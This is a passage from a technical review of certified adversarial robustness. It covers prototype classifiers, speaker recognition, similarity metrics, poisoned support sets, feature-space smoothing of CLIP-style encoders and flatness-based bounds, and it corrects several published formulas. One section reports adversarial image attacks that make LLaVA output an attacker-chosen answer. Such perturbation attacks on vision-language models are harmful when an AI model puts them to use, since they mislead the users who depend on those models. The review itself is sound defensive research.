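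For example, suppose the averaged embedding is at (0, 0), the nearest prototype at (0.4, 0), the next at (0.4, 0.3) and a third at (−0.52, 0). The published formula gives γ = 0.5. Removing the extra square gives γ = 0.15, the distance to the boundary with the second prototype. But the boundary with the third prototype is 0.06 away, so the correct radius is 0.075σ, while the published formula gives 0.63σ. Taking the smallest γ over all the other prototypes fixes the second error and takes little extra computation. The pseudocode repeats both errors, so the paper's certified accuracies may be too high.

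The Lipschitz constant is known, but γ and the distances from g(x) to the prototypes must be estimated from samples. The squared distance from the sample mean of the embedding to a prototype c overestimates the true squared distance on average, because sampling error adds to it. Pautov and colleagues avoid this bias by computing two independent sample means, ĝ₁ and ĝ₂, and using the dot product (ĝ₁ − c)·(ĝ₂ − c), whose expected value is ‖g(x) − c‖².

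Their algorithm puts a confidence interval around each distance and draws more samples until it can determine which prototype is nearest. If 500,000 samples are not enough, it abstains, which happened for 1.2% to 3.8% of images in tests on birds, CIFAR images and a subset of ImageNet. With a small four-layer encoder, certification took 0.04 seconds per image with samples drawn 1,000 at a time and 4.7 seconds with 100,000 at a time.

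Whether this formula or center smoothing gives a smaller limit on movement depends on the scatter of the noisy embeddings. For an input change of σ, the Lipschitz constant limits the averaged embedding's movement to 0.80. If 84% of the noisy embeddings lie within 0.1 of their centre, center smoothing gives about 0.3, even with the factor of 3. If the same share needs a radius of 0.5, center smoothing gives 1.5, and the formula is better. (The two limits apply to different smoothed models, one returning a centre and the other an average.)

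### Recognising speakers

The same approach works for voices, with a centroid of each speaker's stored recordings as the prototype. Korzh, Karimov and colleagues, in *Certification of Speaker Recognition Models to Additive Perturbations*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2025, replace the Lipschitz bound with a tighter formula. They scale the centroids to length 1, so the distance to a boundary is

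γ = g(x)·(c₁ − c₂) / ‖c₁ − c₂‖.

For a single noisy embedding, the same expression lies between −1 and 1. Rescaling it to between 0 and 1 turns it into an ordinary score, with average (1 + γ)/2. The inverse-normal bound for averaged scores then gives the radius

R = σΦ⁻¹((1 + γ)/2).

| Distance to the boundary, γ | Radius from the Lipschitz constant | Radius from the inverse-normal formula |
|---|---|---|
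| 0.10 | 0.13σ | 0.13σ |
| 0.25 | 0.31σ | 0.32σ |
| 0.50 | 0.63σ | 0.67σ |
| 0.90 | 1.13σ | 1.64σ |

The new formula is much better only when the averaged embedding is far from the boundary. In the experiments, σ was usually 0.01 and the certified radii were a few thousandths. A radius of 0.003 is 0.3σ, which corresponds to a γ of about 0.24. At that value, the two formulas differ by less than 2%. This probably explains why Korzh and colleagues describe their improvement over the 2022 method as marginal. Their comparison is also hard to interpret because their version of the older formula repeats the squared denominator.

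These radii are tiny. A three-second clip at 16,000 samples per second has 48,000 samples. If their values run from −1 to 1, as is usual for audio, a radius of 0.003 lets an attacker change about 9,700 of them by the smallest step a 16-bit recording can store. The models kept much of their accuracy under far larger perturbations, though Korzh and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks might lower it towards the certified level.

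The stated confidence is also weak. The method needs a valid interval for the distance to every centroid, and each interval has a 0.1% chance of error. With 1,118 enrolled speakers, the paper's formula gives a total error probability of 67%. Making the intervals only about 40% wider would reduce this to 0.1%, and Korzh and colleagues found that changing the permitted error had little effect on certified accuracy. As in the 2022 paper, the radius should also be the smallest over all rival centroids, not just the radius for the second-nearest.

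Even a corrected certificate would not cover speaker verification, the task of deciding whether two recordings come from the same person, because the formula requires at least two centroids to compare. It also would not cover deepfakes, which are new recordings rather than small changes to an old one. Korzh and colleagues report that ordinary smoothing over a fixed list of speakers gave larger radii than their method. The advantage of certifying embeddings here is that a system can enrol a new speaker without training a new classifier.

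### Similarity between images

Perceptual similarity metrics are models that estimate how alike two images look to a person, usually by comparing their embeddings. Copy-detection systems use them, so an attacker may want to make a copied image score as dissimilar to the original.

Center smoothing can certify these metrics, but *LipSim* (Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) criticises it as slow and excessively loose. Many perceptual distances are squared distances, which satisfy the triangle inequality only approximately. This raises the factor in the bound from 3 to 10, though most of the increase comes from the squaring, since tripling a distance multiplies its square by nine.

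*LipSim* instead uses an encoder with Lipschitz constant 1. The encoder is trained to reproduce the embeddings of DreamSim, a leading metric that combines three large image encoders. Every embedding has length 1, and the distance between two images is 1 minus the cosine similarity of their embeddings, so a change of size ε to one image changes the distance by at most ε.

A sharper result applies when the metric has to choose which of two images, x₀ or x₁, looks more like a reference image x. If M is the difference between the two distances, the choice cannot change within a radius of

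M / ‖f(x₀) − f(x₁)‖.

This radius is the margin divided by the norm of a weight difference, as for any linear head. Treating the pair of distances as one function with a general Lipschitz constant would give only M/2. If the embeddings of x₀ and x₁ are 0.5 apart, the sharper formula gives a radius four times as large. However, developers have to train the encoder under this restriction, whereas smoothing works with an existing one.

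### When the attacker corrupts the examples

So far the attacker has changed the image or recording that the system is classifying. An attacker can also target a few-shot classifier's support examples, which may come from untrusted sources, and a single bad example can shift a prototype. *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (Lai, Xue and colleagues, 2025) certifies predictions against an attacker who may replace up to T support examples with anything but cannot change the test image.

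The LeFCert method works with models such as CLIP, which places images and text in the same embedding space. It scores each class by the distances from the test image to the class's support examples, plus a term for the distance to the embedding of the class name, and predicts the class with the lowest score. In the distance formula, the text term gets less weight when the support examples are close to the class name, which is the reverse of the paper's stated aim.

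LeFCert limits the damage from corrupted examples by dropping the M largest and M smallest distances in each class and adding up the rest. If a class has five support examples at distances 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9 from the test image, and M = 1, the trimmed sum is 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.5 = 1.2.

An attacker who controls one example can raise this sum most by moving the nearest example far away. Trimming removes the corrupted example, and the sum becomes 0.4 + 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.8. To lower the sum, the attacker moves the farthest example very close, which leaves 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.9. The sum therefore stays between 0.9 and 1.8, whatever the corrupted example looks like. In general, corrupting T examples shifts the range of retained distances by T places in the sorted list, as long as T is at most M. (The printed theorem sorts the distances from largest to smallest, which swaps the upper and lower bounds.)

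LeFCert trims the distances between support examples and the class name in the same way, so the whole score has closed-form bounds. It certifies the prediction if the predicted class's highest possible score is below a rival's lowest possible score for every way of dividing the T corruptions between the two classes. The proof needs no random noise or Lipschitz constant, but it assumes that the attacker can't alter the class names.

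On CIFAR images with five classes and ten examples of each, LeFCert classified 98% of test images correctly without an attack, compared with 88% for FCert, an earlier method that also trims distances but ignores text. On a subset of ImageNet, LeFCert's certified accuracy with three corrupted examples was 92%, compared with 70% for FCert. LeFCert without its text term is FCert, so the gain comes from the extra information in the class names, not from a tighter bound on the trimmed sums. The standard test used one image per class in each of ten rounds, or 50 images for five classes, so each image counts for 2 percentage points.

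A variant limits the l2 distance by which the attacker can change each corrupted example. It smooths the encoder, uses the 2022 Lipschitz constant to bound how far each embedding can move, and then tries every choice of corrupted examples to find the worst. With a diffusion model to remove the noise, it certified 48% of images on the ImageNet subset with seven corrupted examples. The other methods certified none, but they defend against a stronger attacker who can change each corrupted example without limit.

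Another variant gives a better guarantee against the original attacker by certifying many test images together. Certifying each image separately assumes the attacker can choose the worst corruptions for that image, but in practice all the images share one support set. With four corrupted examples on the CIFAR images, this joint certificate covered 94%, compared with 37% for FCert.

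## How does feature-space smoothing certify a pretrained image encoder?

Feature-space smoothing, the method of Xia and colleagues, leaves the pretrained encoder's weights unchanged, because retraining a large encoder takes a lot of compute. It averages the encoder's features over noisy copies of an image and gives a provable limit on how far an attack can turn the averaged feature away from the clean one. The certificate is a formula that summarizes the encoder's response to noise in one number per image.

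### The bound on similarity

Let z be the encoder's feature for a clean image x, and let v be its feature for a noisy copy of x, both scaled to length 1. The quantity (1 + v·z)/2 is 1 when the two features point the same way, one half when they are at right angles, and 0 when they are opposite. Its average over noisy copies is the *Gaussian robustness score*, S. A score of 0.95 means the noisy features have an average cosine similarity of 0.9 to the clean one.

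Now suppose an attacker moves the image a distance r, to x′, while z stays fixed as the reference. The bound follows in three steps:

1. Let S′ be the average of the same quantity over noisy copies of x′. Since this is a Gaussian average of something between 0 and 1, the 1/σ bound for averaged scores applies, and S′ is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(S) − r/σ).
2. The quantity is linear in v, so S′ equals (1 + f̂(x′)·z)/2, where f̂(x′) is the averaged feature at x′.
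3. An average of unit vectors has length at most 1. Dividing f̂(x′)·z by that length gives the cosine similarity, so if the dot product is positive, the similarity is at least as large.

The result is

cos(f̂(x′), z) ≥ 2Φ(Φ⁻¹(S) − r/σ) − 1.

With σ = 0.5 and S = 0.95, the bound is 0.90 before any attack, 0.75 at a distance of 0.25, and zero at 0.82. The bound no longer holds below zero, because dividing a negative number by a length under 1 makes it more negative. This doesn't matter to a defender, since a negative similarity offers no protection anyway.

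Xia and colleagues count a feature as protected while its similarity stays above 0.5. Setting the bound to 0.5 and solving for r gives the radius

r = σ(Φ⁻¹(S) − Φ⁻¹(0.75)).

In the example, this distance is 0.5 × (1.645 − 0.674) = 0.49. The Lipschitz constant for averaged embeddings would guarantee a similarity of only about 0.13 at the same distance, so the inverse-normal step gives a stronger guarantee here.

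The lemma behind step 1 is false as printed because it lets the reference feature move with the image. If an encoder gave one tiny region of images the opposite feature, the score would jump at the region's edge. The lemma is true when the reference feature is fixed, and the certificate needs only that version.

A similarity of 0.5, or a turn of 60 degrees, is a weak guarantee against an attacker with a particular target. If the target's feature is at right angles to the clean one, the attacked feature can come within 30 degrees of it, a similarity of 0.87.

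Xia and colleagues give a general formula for this. If the clean feature has similarity a to a target vector and the attacked feature has similarity γ to the clean one, the attacked feature's similarity to the target is within √((1 − γ²)(1 − a²)) of γa. They present this range as holding for every permitted attack, but their proof assumes that the similarity between the clean and attacked features is exactly γ, while a certificate only guarantees that it is at least γ. For γ = 0.5 and a = 0.9, the range is 0.07 to 0.83, which excludes 0.9, the similarity to the target when the feature doesn't change. The lower end is still a valid guarantee in this example.

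### From similarity to a label

A guarantee on labels requires a head that maps the feature to a label. Suppose the head compares the feature with one unit vector per class, or per caption in a search, and picks the most similar vector. Let g be the feature's similarity to the chosen vector minus its similarity to another vector, and let ρ be the similarity between those two vectors.

This is a linear head, so the distance from z to the boundary is the margin divided by the norm of the weight difference, g/√(2(1 − ρ)). Because z has length 1, that distance is also the sine of the angle between z and the boundary. The cosine of the same angle is

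γ = √(1 − g²/(2(1 − ρ))),

and the winner stays ahead of this rival as long as the attacked feature's similarity to z exceeds γ. Taking the largest γ over all rivals and putting it in place of 0.5 gives the certified radius for the label:

r = σ(Φ⁻¹(S) − Φ⁻¹((1 + γ)/2)).

This example again uses S = 0.95 and σ = 0.5. If the class vectors are at right angles and the gap is 0.9, then γ is 0.77 and the label radius is 0.22. If the class vectors have a similarity of 0.5 and the gap is 0.3, then γ is 0.95, and the formula gives a negative number, so there is no certificate.

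The second failure occurs even without an attack, because the certificate compares the smoothed feature with the clean, unsmoothed one. Noise alone lowers the guaranteed similarity to 0.90. For classes this similar, with a gap of 0.3, the radius is positive only if the score is above 0.977.

### Making the encoder steadier under noise

Ordinary encoders have low robustness scores because they were not trained on heavily noisy images. Xia and colleagues add two small networks around the encoder and train only those.

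The first is a *denoiser* with about 10 million parameters, which cleans each noisy copy before the encoder processes it. Its training loss combines the difference between the cleaned image and the original with one minus the cosine similarity between their features. The second term matters because an image can look clean and still have a shifted feature.

The second network, the *mapper*, adds a correction to the encoder's output. The correction depends on the noise level and pushes the feature towards the clean one. Two further terms in the mapper's loss keep the features usable downstream. One matches the mean and spread of each feature coordinate to those of clean features, and the other penalises any correction when the noise level is zero.

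The proof still works because its only assumption about the encoder is that the features have length 1, so the system has to rescale each corrected feature to that length before averaging.

Xia and colleagues trained these modules on only 5,000 images from 50 ImageNet classes because sampling takes so much computation. They tested on 2,500 other images from the same 50 classes, with 10,000 noisy copies of each. Besides CLIP, they used SigLIP 2 and EVA-CLIP, which are also trained on images paired with text. The table gives the average radius for a similarity of 0.5 and the share of images with a radius of at least 0.25.

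| Encoder | Noise σ | Average radius, encoder alone | Average radius, with modules | Radius ≥ 0.25, encoder alone | Radius ≥ 0.25, with modules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.25 | 0.118 | 0.267 | 0.1% | 63.0% |
| SigLIP 2 | 0.25 | 0.130 | 0.304 | 2.0% | 81.6% |
| EVA-CLIP | 0.25 | 0.068 | 0.248 | 0.0% | 53.4% |
| CLIP | 0.50 | 0.101 | 0.455 | 2.6% | 94.3% |
| SigLIP 2 | 0.50 | 0.134 | 0.514 | 5.6% | 98.1% |
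| EVA-CLIP | 0.50 | 0.009 | 0.363 | 0.1% | 74.0% |

Doubling the noise helped only with the modules. Without them, the features deteriorated as fast as the factor σ grew. For CLIP at σ = 0.5, the average radii correspond to similarities under noise of about 0.62 without the modules and 0.89 with them.

The denoiser increases the label radius more than the mapper does. In an ImageNet classification test with CLIP, the average radius was 0.34 with neither module, 0.62 with the mapper alone, 0.73 with the denoiser alone and 0.82 with both.

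### Certified labels on ImageNet

For classification, Xia and colleagues trained a one-layer head for one pass through the data and compared their certificate with ordinary smoothing by majority vote. Both methods used the same encoders and modules, with σ = 0.5. All figures except the average radius are percentages of test images.

| Encoder | Certificate | Accuracy, unaltered images | Certified at 0.25 | Certified at 0.50 | Certified at 1.00 | Average radius |
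|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Feature-space | 95.9 | 79.0 | 72.6 | 50.0 | 0.82 |
| CLIP | Majority vote | 95.6 | 79.0 | 73.3 | 53.0 | 0.83 |
| SigLIP 2 | Feature-space | 97.7 | 85.6 | 81.3 | 64.0 | 1.14 |
| SigLIP 2 | Majority vote | 97.6 | 86.2 | 80.9 | 67.6 | 1.23 |
| EVA-CLIP | Feature-space | 96.6 | 76.3 | 71.3 | 57.3 | 0.91 |
| EVA-CLIP | Majority vote | 96.4 | 76.6 | 71.0 | 54.5 | 0.83 |

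These numbers should not be compared with the ImageNet results of Cohen and colleagues, because telling 50 classes apart is much easier than telling 1,000 apart. In the table, the two certificates look about equally good. That would be impressive for a method that does not count class votes, but the comparison has two problems.

The first is sampling error. For majority votes, Xia and colleagues computed a lower confidence bound on the winning share, as a certificate requires. For the robustness score, they describe only the average over 10,000 noisy copies. This average is a point estimate and may be higher than the true value.

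This matters more when the radius is small. With 10,000 copies and a 0.1% chance of error, Hoeffding's inequality lowers a score of 0.95 to 0.931. The feature radius then falls from 0.49 to 0.41 and the label radius from 0.22 to 0.14.

A proper bound would reduce larger radii more. Suppose an image's feature coincides with its class vector and the other class vectors are at right angles to it. A label radius of 1.0 then requires a score of 0.9989. Hoeffding's inequality would cut that radius to about 0.5, and a Chernoff bound, which is better suited to averages near 1, would cut it to about 0.85. The figures in the 1.00 column would therefore shrink, perhaps by a lot, but the method would still be valid.

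The second problem is harder to fix. The label radii are too large to follow from the feature radii in the earlier table.

γ is at least zero for any class vectors, so under the published formula the label radius can exceed the feature radius by at most σΦ⁻¹(0.75), which is 0.34 at this noise level. A label radius of 1.00 therefore requires a feature radius of at least 0.66. Yet only 9.2% of the CLIP images had a feature radius of even 0.625, while 50.0% supposedly had a label radius of 1.00. The corresponding shares are 19.4% and 64.0% for SigLIP 2, and 4.1% and 57.3% for EVA-CLIP.

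Xia and colleagues attribute the larger label radii to geometry, arguing that a feature may move far without crossing a class boundary. This is true of features in general, but it can have little effect in their formula. When the class vectors are at right angles, even a perfect match has a γ of 0.71. This is a stricter requirement than 0.5, so the label radius should be smaller than the feature radius.

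A more likely explanation is that they measured the score in a different place. The trained head turns each feature into a new vector before comparing it with the class vectors, and the method allows smoothing of the deepest layer. A layer trained to separate classes would pull images of one class together and so raise the similarity under noise. The certificate could then be valid for the encoder and head combined, but it would not follow from a certificate on the encoder, and anyone who attached a different head would have to measure the score again.

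### Why caption search is harder

Caption search tests the encoder without a trained head. Xia and colleagues took 5,000 test images from COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, and used each encoder to find the matching caption for each image by similarity alone. These are the results for the top-ranked caption, in percent except for the average radius.

| Encoder | Noise σ | Accuracy, unaltered images | Certified at 0 | Certified at 0.125 | Certified at 0.25 | Average radius |
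|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.125 | 56.1 | 51.9 | 19.6 | 16.8 | 0.068 |
| CLIP | 0.25 | 56.1 | 45.2 | 19.6 | 10.8 | 0.100 |
| CLIP | 0.50 | 56.1 | 26.8 | 5.8 | 4.4 | 0.035 |
| SigLIP 2 | 0.125 | 67.7 | 65.4 | 32.4 | 29.2 | 0.115 |
| SigLIP 2 | 0.25 | 67.7 | 60.1 | 27.3 | 20.6 | 0.141 |
| SigLIP 2 | 0.50 | 67.7 | 43.9 | 13.0 | 10.5 | 0.103 |

Many COCO captions describe similar scenes, so the best wrong caption is often nearly as close to the image as the right one. If the right caption leads by 0.05 and the two captions have a similarity of 0.8 to each other, γ is 0.997. The noisy features must then have an average similarity of more than 0.997 to the clean features to certify any radius. Because the gap is squared in the formula, halving it would require the average to be about four times closer to 1.

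This also explains why σ = 0.5, the better setting for feature radii, was the worst here. More noise increases the radius of images that pass the threshold but stops many others from passing it.

Some of the retrieval figures look wrong. For CLIP at σ = 0.25, certified accuracy was 9.3% at radii of both 0.375 and 0.50. Even with a generous γ of 0.9, a radius of 0.50 would need a score of 0.9999, while on ImageNet at the same noise level only 2% of images reached 0.985. In the same retrieval test, 19.6% of images had a certificate at a radius of 0.125 for the top caption, but only 17.3% had one for keeping a correct caption among the top five, although the second condition is easier to meet.

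### What the formula throws away

The published label formula first asks how far the feature can turn in any direction and then assumes that it turns straight towards the nearest rival. One can avoid this loss by smoothing the gap itself, as Korzh and colleagues do for speaker recognition. With d for the unit vector that points from the rival's class vector to the winner's, their radius is

σΦ⁻¹((1 + f̂(x)·d)/2).

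The table compares the two formulas for S = 0.95 and σ = 0.5, assuming that noise shortens the averaged feature to 0.9 of its length without changing its direction.

| Score gap | Similarity of the class vectors | Radius from the similarity bound | Radius from the smoothed gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.0 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| 0.30 | 0.5 | None | 0.17 |
| 0.05 | 0.8 | None | 0.04 |

If noise also turns the feature towards the rival, the second formula gives a smaller value, which in extreme cases is below the first formula's. Both values are sound when computed from valid bounds, so a defender who allows for the error in both can report the larger one.

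The smoothed gap depends on the class vectors, so it has to be computed for each head, whereas a certificate on the features alone would cover every head at once. The features of the noisy copies are the same for every head of this kind, so one can store them and compute the gap for a new set of classes without running the encoder again. The confidence bounds would have to cover all the rivals and heads tested.

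Both formulas use only the average of the noisy features, not their spread. This discards useful information, especially for similarities. With a score of 0.95, the worst case in the proof is an encoder that returns exactly the clean feature for 95% of noisy copies and its opposite for the other 5%. An encoder trained on photographs is unlikely to behave like that.

A numerical certificate could exclude this case with the method that Kumar and colleagues developed for confidence scores. Suppose 90% of the noisy features have a similarity of 0.95 to the clean one and 10% have a similarity of 0.45. The average is again 0.9, so the closed-form feature radius is 0.49. Bounding the share of noisy copies above each similarity level gives a radius of 1.28. With 10,000 copies, levels fixed in advance and a 0.1% chance of error, the radius is still about 0.86. The extra computation is a one-dimensional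 search over numbers that the method has already collected.

The last step of the derivation also loosens the bound, because it allows the averaged feature a length of 1 although noise shortens it. If the length at the attacked image is 0.8, a dot product of 0.5 means a similarity of 0.625. To use the shorter length, a certificate would need an upper bound on it after the attack as well as before.

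### Attacks on features and attacks on labels

Xia and colleagues also attacked the protected encoders, with full access to the denoiser, the mapper and the encoder. They used projected gradient descent and APGD, a version that adjusts its step size automatically, to make the attacked image's feature as dissimilar as possible to the clean one.

With an l2 change of 8, projected gradient descent left 79.8% of CLIP's features above a similarity of 0.5, while APGD left only 5.4%. Anyone who had run only projected gradient descent would have badly overestimated the encoder's robustness.

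Even against APGD, 58.2% of the features survived a change of 4, almost nine times the average certified radius. Much of this gap is probably due to the certificate's very pessimistic worst case, but a stronger attack might narrow it by breaking more of the features.

The classification results under attack are stranger. The table gives APGD results for CLIP with both modules at σ = 0.5.

| Size of the l2 change | Features with similarity above 0.5 | Classification accuracy |
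|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100.0% | 86.8% |
| 1 | 100.0% | 87.0% |
| 2 | 98.0% | 86.2% |
| 4 | 58.2% | 86.8% |
| 8 | 5.4% | 86.6% |
| 16 | 0.6% | 86.2% |

At a change of 16, almost no feature resembles the clean one, yet accuracy is within a point of its starting value. Xia and colleagues take this as a sign that classification is robust over a wide range of attack sizes.

It shows much less than that, because the attack was optimized to turn the feature in whichever direction was easiest, not to change the label. In a feature space with hundreds of dimensions, most directions have no effect on the scores from a head with 50 class vectors. Suppose the attack leaves a similarity of 0.1 to the clean feature and puts everything else into a direction at right angles to all the class vectors. A gap of 0.9 shrinks to 0.09, but the ranking of the classes doesn't change, so the label stays the same after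 a turn of 84 degrees. In the earlier example with the same gap, a turn of 40 degrees straight towards the rival would have changed the label.

The majority-vote classifier had nearly the same result, 84.8% at a change of 16. With 10,000 noisy copies, its certificates cannot extend beyond about 1.6. Both classifiers withstood an attack ten times that size, probably because the attack was poorly directed rather than because both defences are very strong.

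A proper test would try to raise a wrong class's score above the correct one, using gradients averaged over many noisy copies of the image to attack the smoothed classifier itself. Without that test, the 86% is an upper bound on robust accuracy that may be far too high. Certified accuracy is lower than accuracy under the attack that was used, but this is weak evidence that the certificate is correct, since a somewhat too large certificate could pass the same check.

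### Protection without a certificate: LLaVA and OpenFlamingo

The most striking results from Xia and colleagues are for LLaVA-1.5-7B and OpenFlamingo-9B, two language models that take images as well as text, but none of these results is certified. They explain that smoothing a whole language model and certifying its text output would be too difficult and require too much computation, so they smoothed only the image encoder and measured how well the attacks worked. They tested open models because the method needs access to the encoder's computations.

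The attacks changed each pixel value by up to 16/255 to make the model respond as if it had seen a different image or give an answer chosen in advance. The table gives LLaVA's results under FOA, which Xia and colleagues describe as the strongest of the three attacks they used.

| Task | Accuracy without attack, original / smoothed | Accuracy under attack, original / smoothed | Attacker's answer produced, original / smoothed |
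|---|---|---|---|
| Captioning | 92% / 92% | 1% / 65% | 94% / 6% |
| Classification, ten classes | 92.4% / 92.4% | 3.8% / 87.2% | 81.0% / 0.2% |
| Multiple-choice questions | 54% / 54% | 22% / 43% | 22% / 0% |

(For captions, another language model judged the similarity between texts, and the threshold for a successful attack was lower than the threshold for a correct caption.)

Two existing defences, FARE and TeCoA, replace the encoder with one trained on attacked images. Under the same attack, captioning accuracy was 19% with FARE and 21% with TeCoA. Smoothing also hardly affected accuracy without an attack, whereas TeCoA lowered it to 88.2% on the classification task. Doubling the attack size to 32/255 cut the smoothed model's classification accuracy to 35.2%, and the model gave the attacker's answer 24.2% of the time.

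The theorem does not explain these large improvements. The system averaged only eight noisy copies per image. Even if all eight features matched the clean one, the lower confidence bound on the score would be 0.001^(1/8), or 0.42, while certifying a radius for similarity 0.5 requires a bound above 0.75. The average of eight features is also less stable than the exact average in the theorem. With a score of 0.95, the two can typically differ by as much as 0.15.

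Another obstacle is that the attack is much larger than the average certified radii, which were about 0.3 or less at this noise level. Changing every value in a 224 by 224 colour image by 16/255 amounts to an l2 distance of about 24. The certified radii also apply to a single feature for the whole image, while LLaVA uses a separate feature for each patch.

Under FOA in the classification task, the smoothed encoders with higher feature similarity had lower accuracy. The smoothed original encoder kept an average similarity of 0.600 to its clean features and had 87.2% accuracy. Smoothed FARE had a similarity of 0.681 and 66.2% accuracy, and smoothed TeCoA had a similarity of 0.714 and 58.8% accuracy. Each encoder has its own feature space, so a similarity of 0.6 may not mean the same thing in all three. Still, these results are a reason not to rank encoders by feature similarity, the quantity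 that the certificate bounds, since a model that hardly distinguishes between images would also have very high similarity.

*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) certifies the output of such models without a guarantee on features. The method sorts the model's responses into a few categories, such as harmful and harmless, or the commands a service robot can carry out. Smoothing can then count votes for those categories as it does for labels. The resulting certificate covers the whole model, but it guarantees only the category of the response.

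Certifying the image alone also leaves the text open to attack. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* points out that certificates for a single kind of input are insufficient when an attacker changes both at once. It derives a joint certificate by solving for the worst case under a combination of continuous noise for pixels and discrete noise for words.

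## Can the flatness of the loss certify a classifier?

Another approach to certification starts from the network's weights. *Flatness* is how little a network's loss changes when its weights change slightly. The loss here is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.105, and 0.5 gives 0.693.

Robust networks tend to have a loss that is flat in the weights, even though an attacker changes only the input. *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (2021) reports a correlation of 0.85, across many trained networks, between flatness and performance on attacked test images. Some activation functions broke the pattern by making networks flatter without clearly making them more robust. A correlation across networks also can't certify any particular input.

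### Turning a feature change into a weight change

The last layer of a network multiplies a weight matrix W by the feature vector z. Because only the product matters, a change in the features has the same effect as some change in the weights. For example, with weights (3, 4) and features (2, 1), the score is 10. Raising the first feature by 10% gives 3 × 2.2 + 4 = 10.6, and so does raising the first weight by 10%. In general, for any matrix A,

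W(z + Az) = (W + WA)z.

*Relative Flatness and Generalization* (Petzka, Kamp and colleagues, 2020) uses this identity to study how well networks perform on new data. It averages the loss over a dataset and applies the same matrix A to every example. *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness* (Walter, Adilova and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) uses the same identity to derive a certificate for individual inputs. Each input has its own attack, and so its own A.

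They measure flatness by its opposite, *relative sharpness*. For one input it has the closed form

κ = ‖W‖² ‖z‖² Σⱼ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ),

where ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared last-layer weights and pⱼ is the probability of class j. The last two factors are the total curvature of the loss with respect to those weights. Curvature alone would be a poor measure, because in a ReLU network one can double the features and halve the last-layer weights without changing any output. That would quadruple the curvature, but κ stays the same.

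The sum over classes depends only on the network's confidence. With two classes, it is 0.5 when the probabilities are equal, 0.18 when they are 0.9 and 0.1, and 0.02 when they are 0.99 and 0.01. The loss is therefore flat where the network is confident, whether or not its prediction is correct.

### The bound on the loss

Suppose an attacker changes the input by a distance d. Let the encoder have Lipschitz constant L, and let every feature vector have length at least a. The argument of Walter and colleagues has four steps:

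1. The features move by at most Ld. As a fraction of their length, this is at most Δ = Ld/a.
2. By the identity, this has the same effect as changing the weights by ΔWA, where A only rotates or reflects.
3. A Taylor expansion splits the change in loss into a first-order term proportional to Δ, a second-order term of at most κΔ²/2, and a remainder. For inputs of length at most 1, the paper bounds the remainder by kmL³Δ³/24, where k is the number of classes and m the number of features.
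4. At a minimum of the loss the gradient is zero, so the first-order term disappears.

The loss can then rise by at most

κΔ²/2 + kmL³Δ³/24.

A certificate for a loss tolerance ε is the largest d for which this bound stays within ε. It can also guarantee the predicted label, because a class with a probability above one half is always the one predicted, and the correct class has such a probability while the loss is below log 2, or 0.693. An input with a loss of 0.105 can therefore use a tolerance of 0.693 − 0.105 = 0.588.

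### Two ways to get the radius

One can set the bound equal to ε and solve for Δ by bisection, since the bound increases with Δ. The radius is then d = aΔ/L.

The alternative is a formula. The preprint's appendix solves the cubic equation by Cardano's method and summarises the result by its dominant terms:

d ∝ ε^(1/3) / (Lκ^(1/3)) + akmL²/κ.

This formula is wrong even if the bound is correct. Its second term doesn't depend on ε, so the radius would be positive at a tolerance of zero, where the cubic gives zero. That term also grows with L, which wrongly implies that a less stable encoder is safer. The derivation divides the cubic by the wrong coefficient, uses 9 where Cardano's formula has 27, and adds a term that it should subtract.

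The correct solution to the cubic behaves more simply. When the tolerance is small, the quadratic term dominates and the radius is about (a/L)√(2ε/κ). As κ approaches zero, the radius approaches a ceiling of (a/L)(24ε/(kmL³))^(1/3), which the paper states correctly.

Both approximations slightly overstate the solution, because each ignores one of the two terms. To stay on the safe side, one can allow each term half of the tolerance, which gives

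Δ = min(√(ε/κ), (12ε/(kmL³))^(1/3)).

The ceiling is low for networks of ordinary size. With 10 classes, 512 features, a tolerance of 0.5, both L and a equal to 10, and inputs scaled to a length of at most 1, it is about 0.013. Walter and colleagues wanted to explain how flatness and robustness are related, and they acknowledge that they did not intend the bound as a tight practical guarantee.

### Flattening a network without changing its labels

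To test that relationship, they trained four kinds of image network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, then multiplied the last-layer weights by a factor s between 0.25 and 50. In the paper's formulas, which have no constant terms in the last layer, this multiplies every score by s. The ranking of the classes and the true radius of every input stay the same.

Relative sharpness can change by several orders of magnitude when the weights are scaled. For a two-class network that has a score gap of 5 before scaling, in units where ‖W‖²‖z‖² is initially 1, κ is 0.035 at half scale, 0.013 at the original scale and about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ at five times the scale. Larger weights raise the first factor, but they also make the network more confident, which shrinks the last factor much faster.

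The main experiment used a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a weak attack that moved each image by up to 0.025 in l2 distance. The original network kept 90.33% accuracy under this attack. As s increased, the rise in loss along the attack's path shrank towards zero for most images. At s = 50 the loss was almost constant for some distance and then rose suddenly. Walter and colleagues call the flat stretch a basin and found that images with lower sharpness at the original scale had wider basins. The correlation was weaker on CIFAR-100.

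These results support the claim that sharpness governs how fast the loss rises near an input, but they don't show that flattening the loss makes a network more robust. Scaling doesn't move the decision boundary, though it does hide how close an input is to it. At s = 50, the loss stays close to zero until the gap between the top two scores has almost vanished, then rises suddenly at roughly the boundary.

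A comparison with adversarial training supports the same conclusion. The adversarially trained ResNet-18 had basins about 20 times as wide as those of the ordinary network. Its curvature was similar, and slightly higher in the values the paper gives (1.0 against 0.6), because the network was less confident.

Scaling can also make an attack fail without making the network more robust. Under projected gradient descent with pixel changes of up to 8/255, accuracy was 0% at the original scale and 93% at s = 100, the same as on unaltered images. But the scaled networks also misclassified every adversarial image found at the original scale. The attack had failed because the loss was too flat for its gradient to be useful, a problem known as *gradient masking*.

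### Flat regions where the classifier is wrong

Walter and colleagues also measured sharpness at each step of a successful attack. It rose quickly to a peak and then fell almost to zero while the loss kept increasing. The adversarial images ended up in very flat regions, which the paper calls the "Uncanny Valley".

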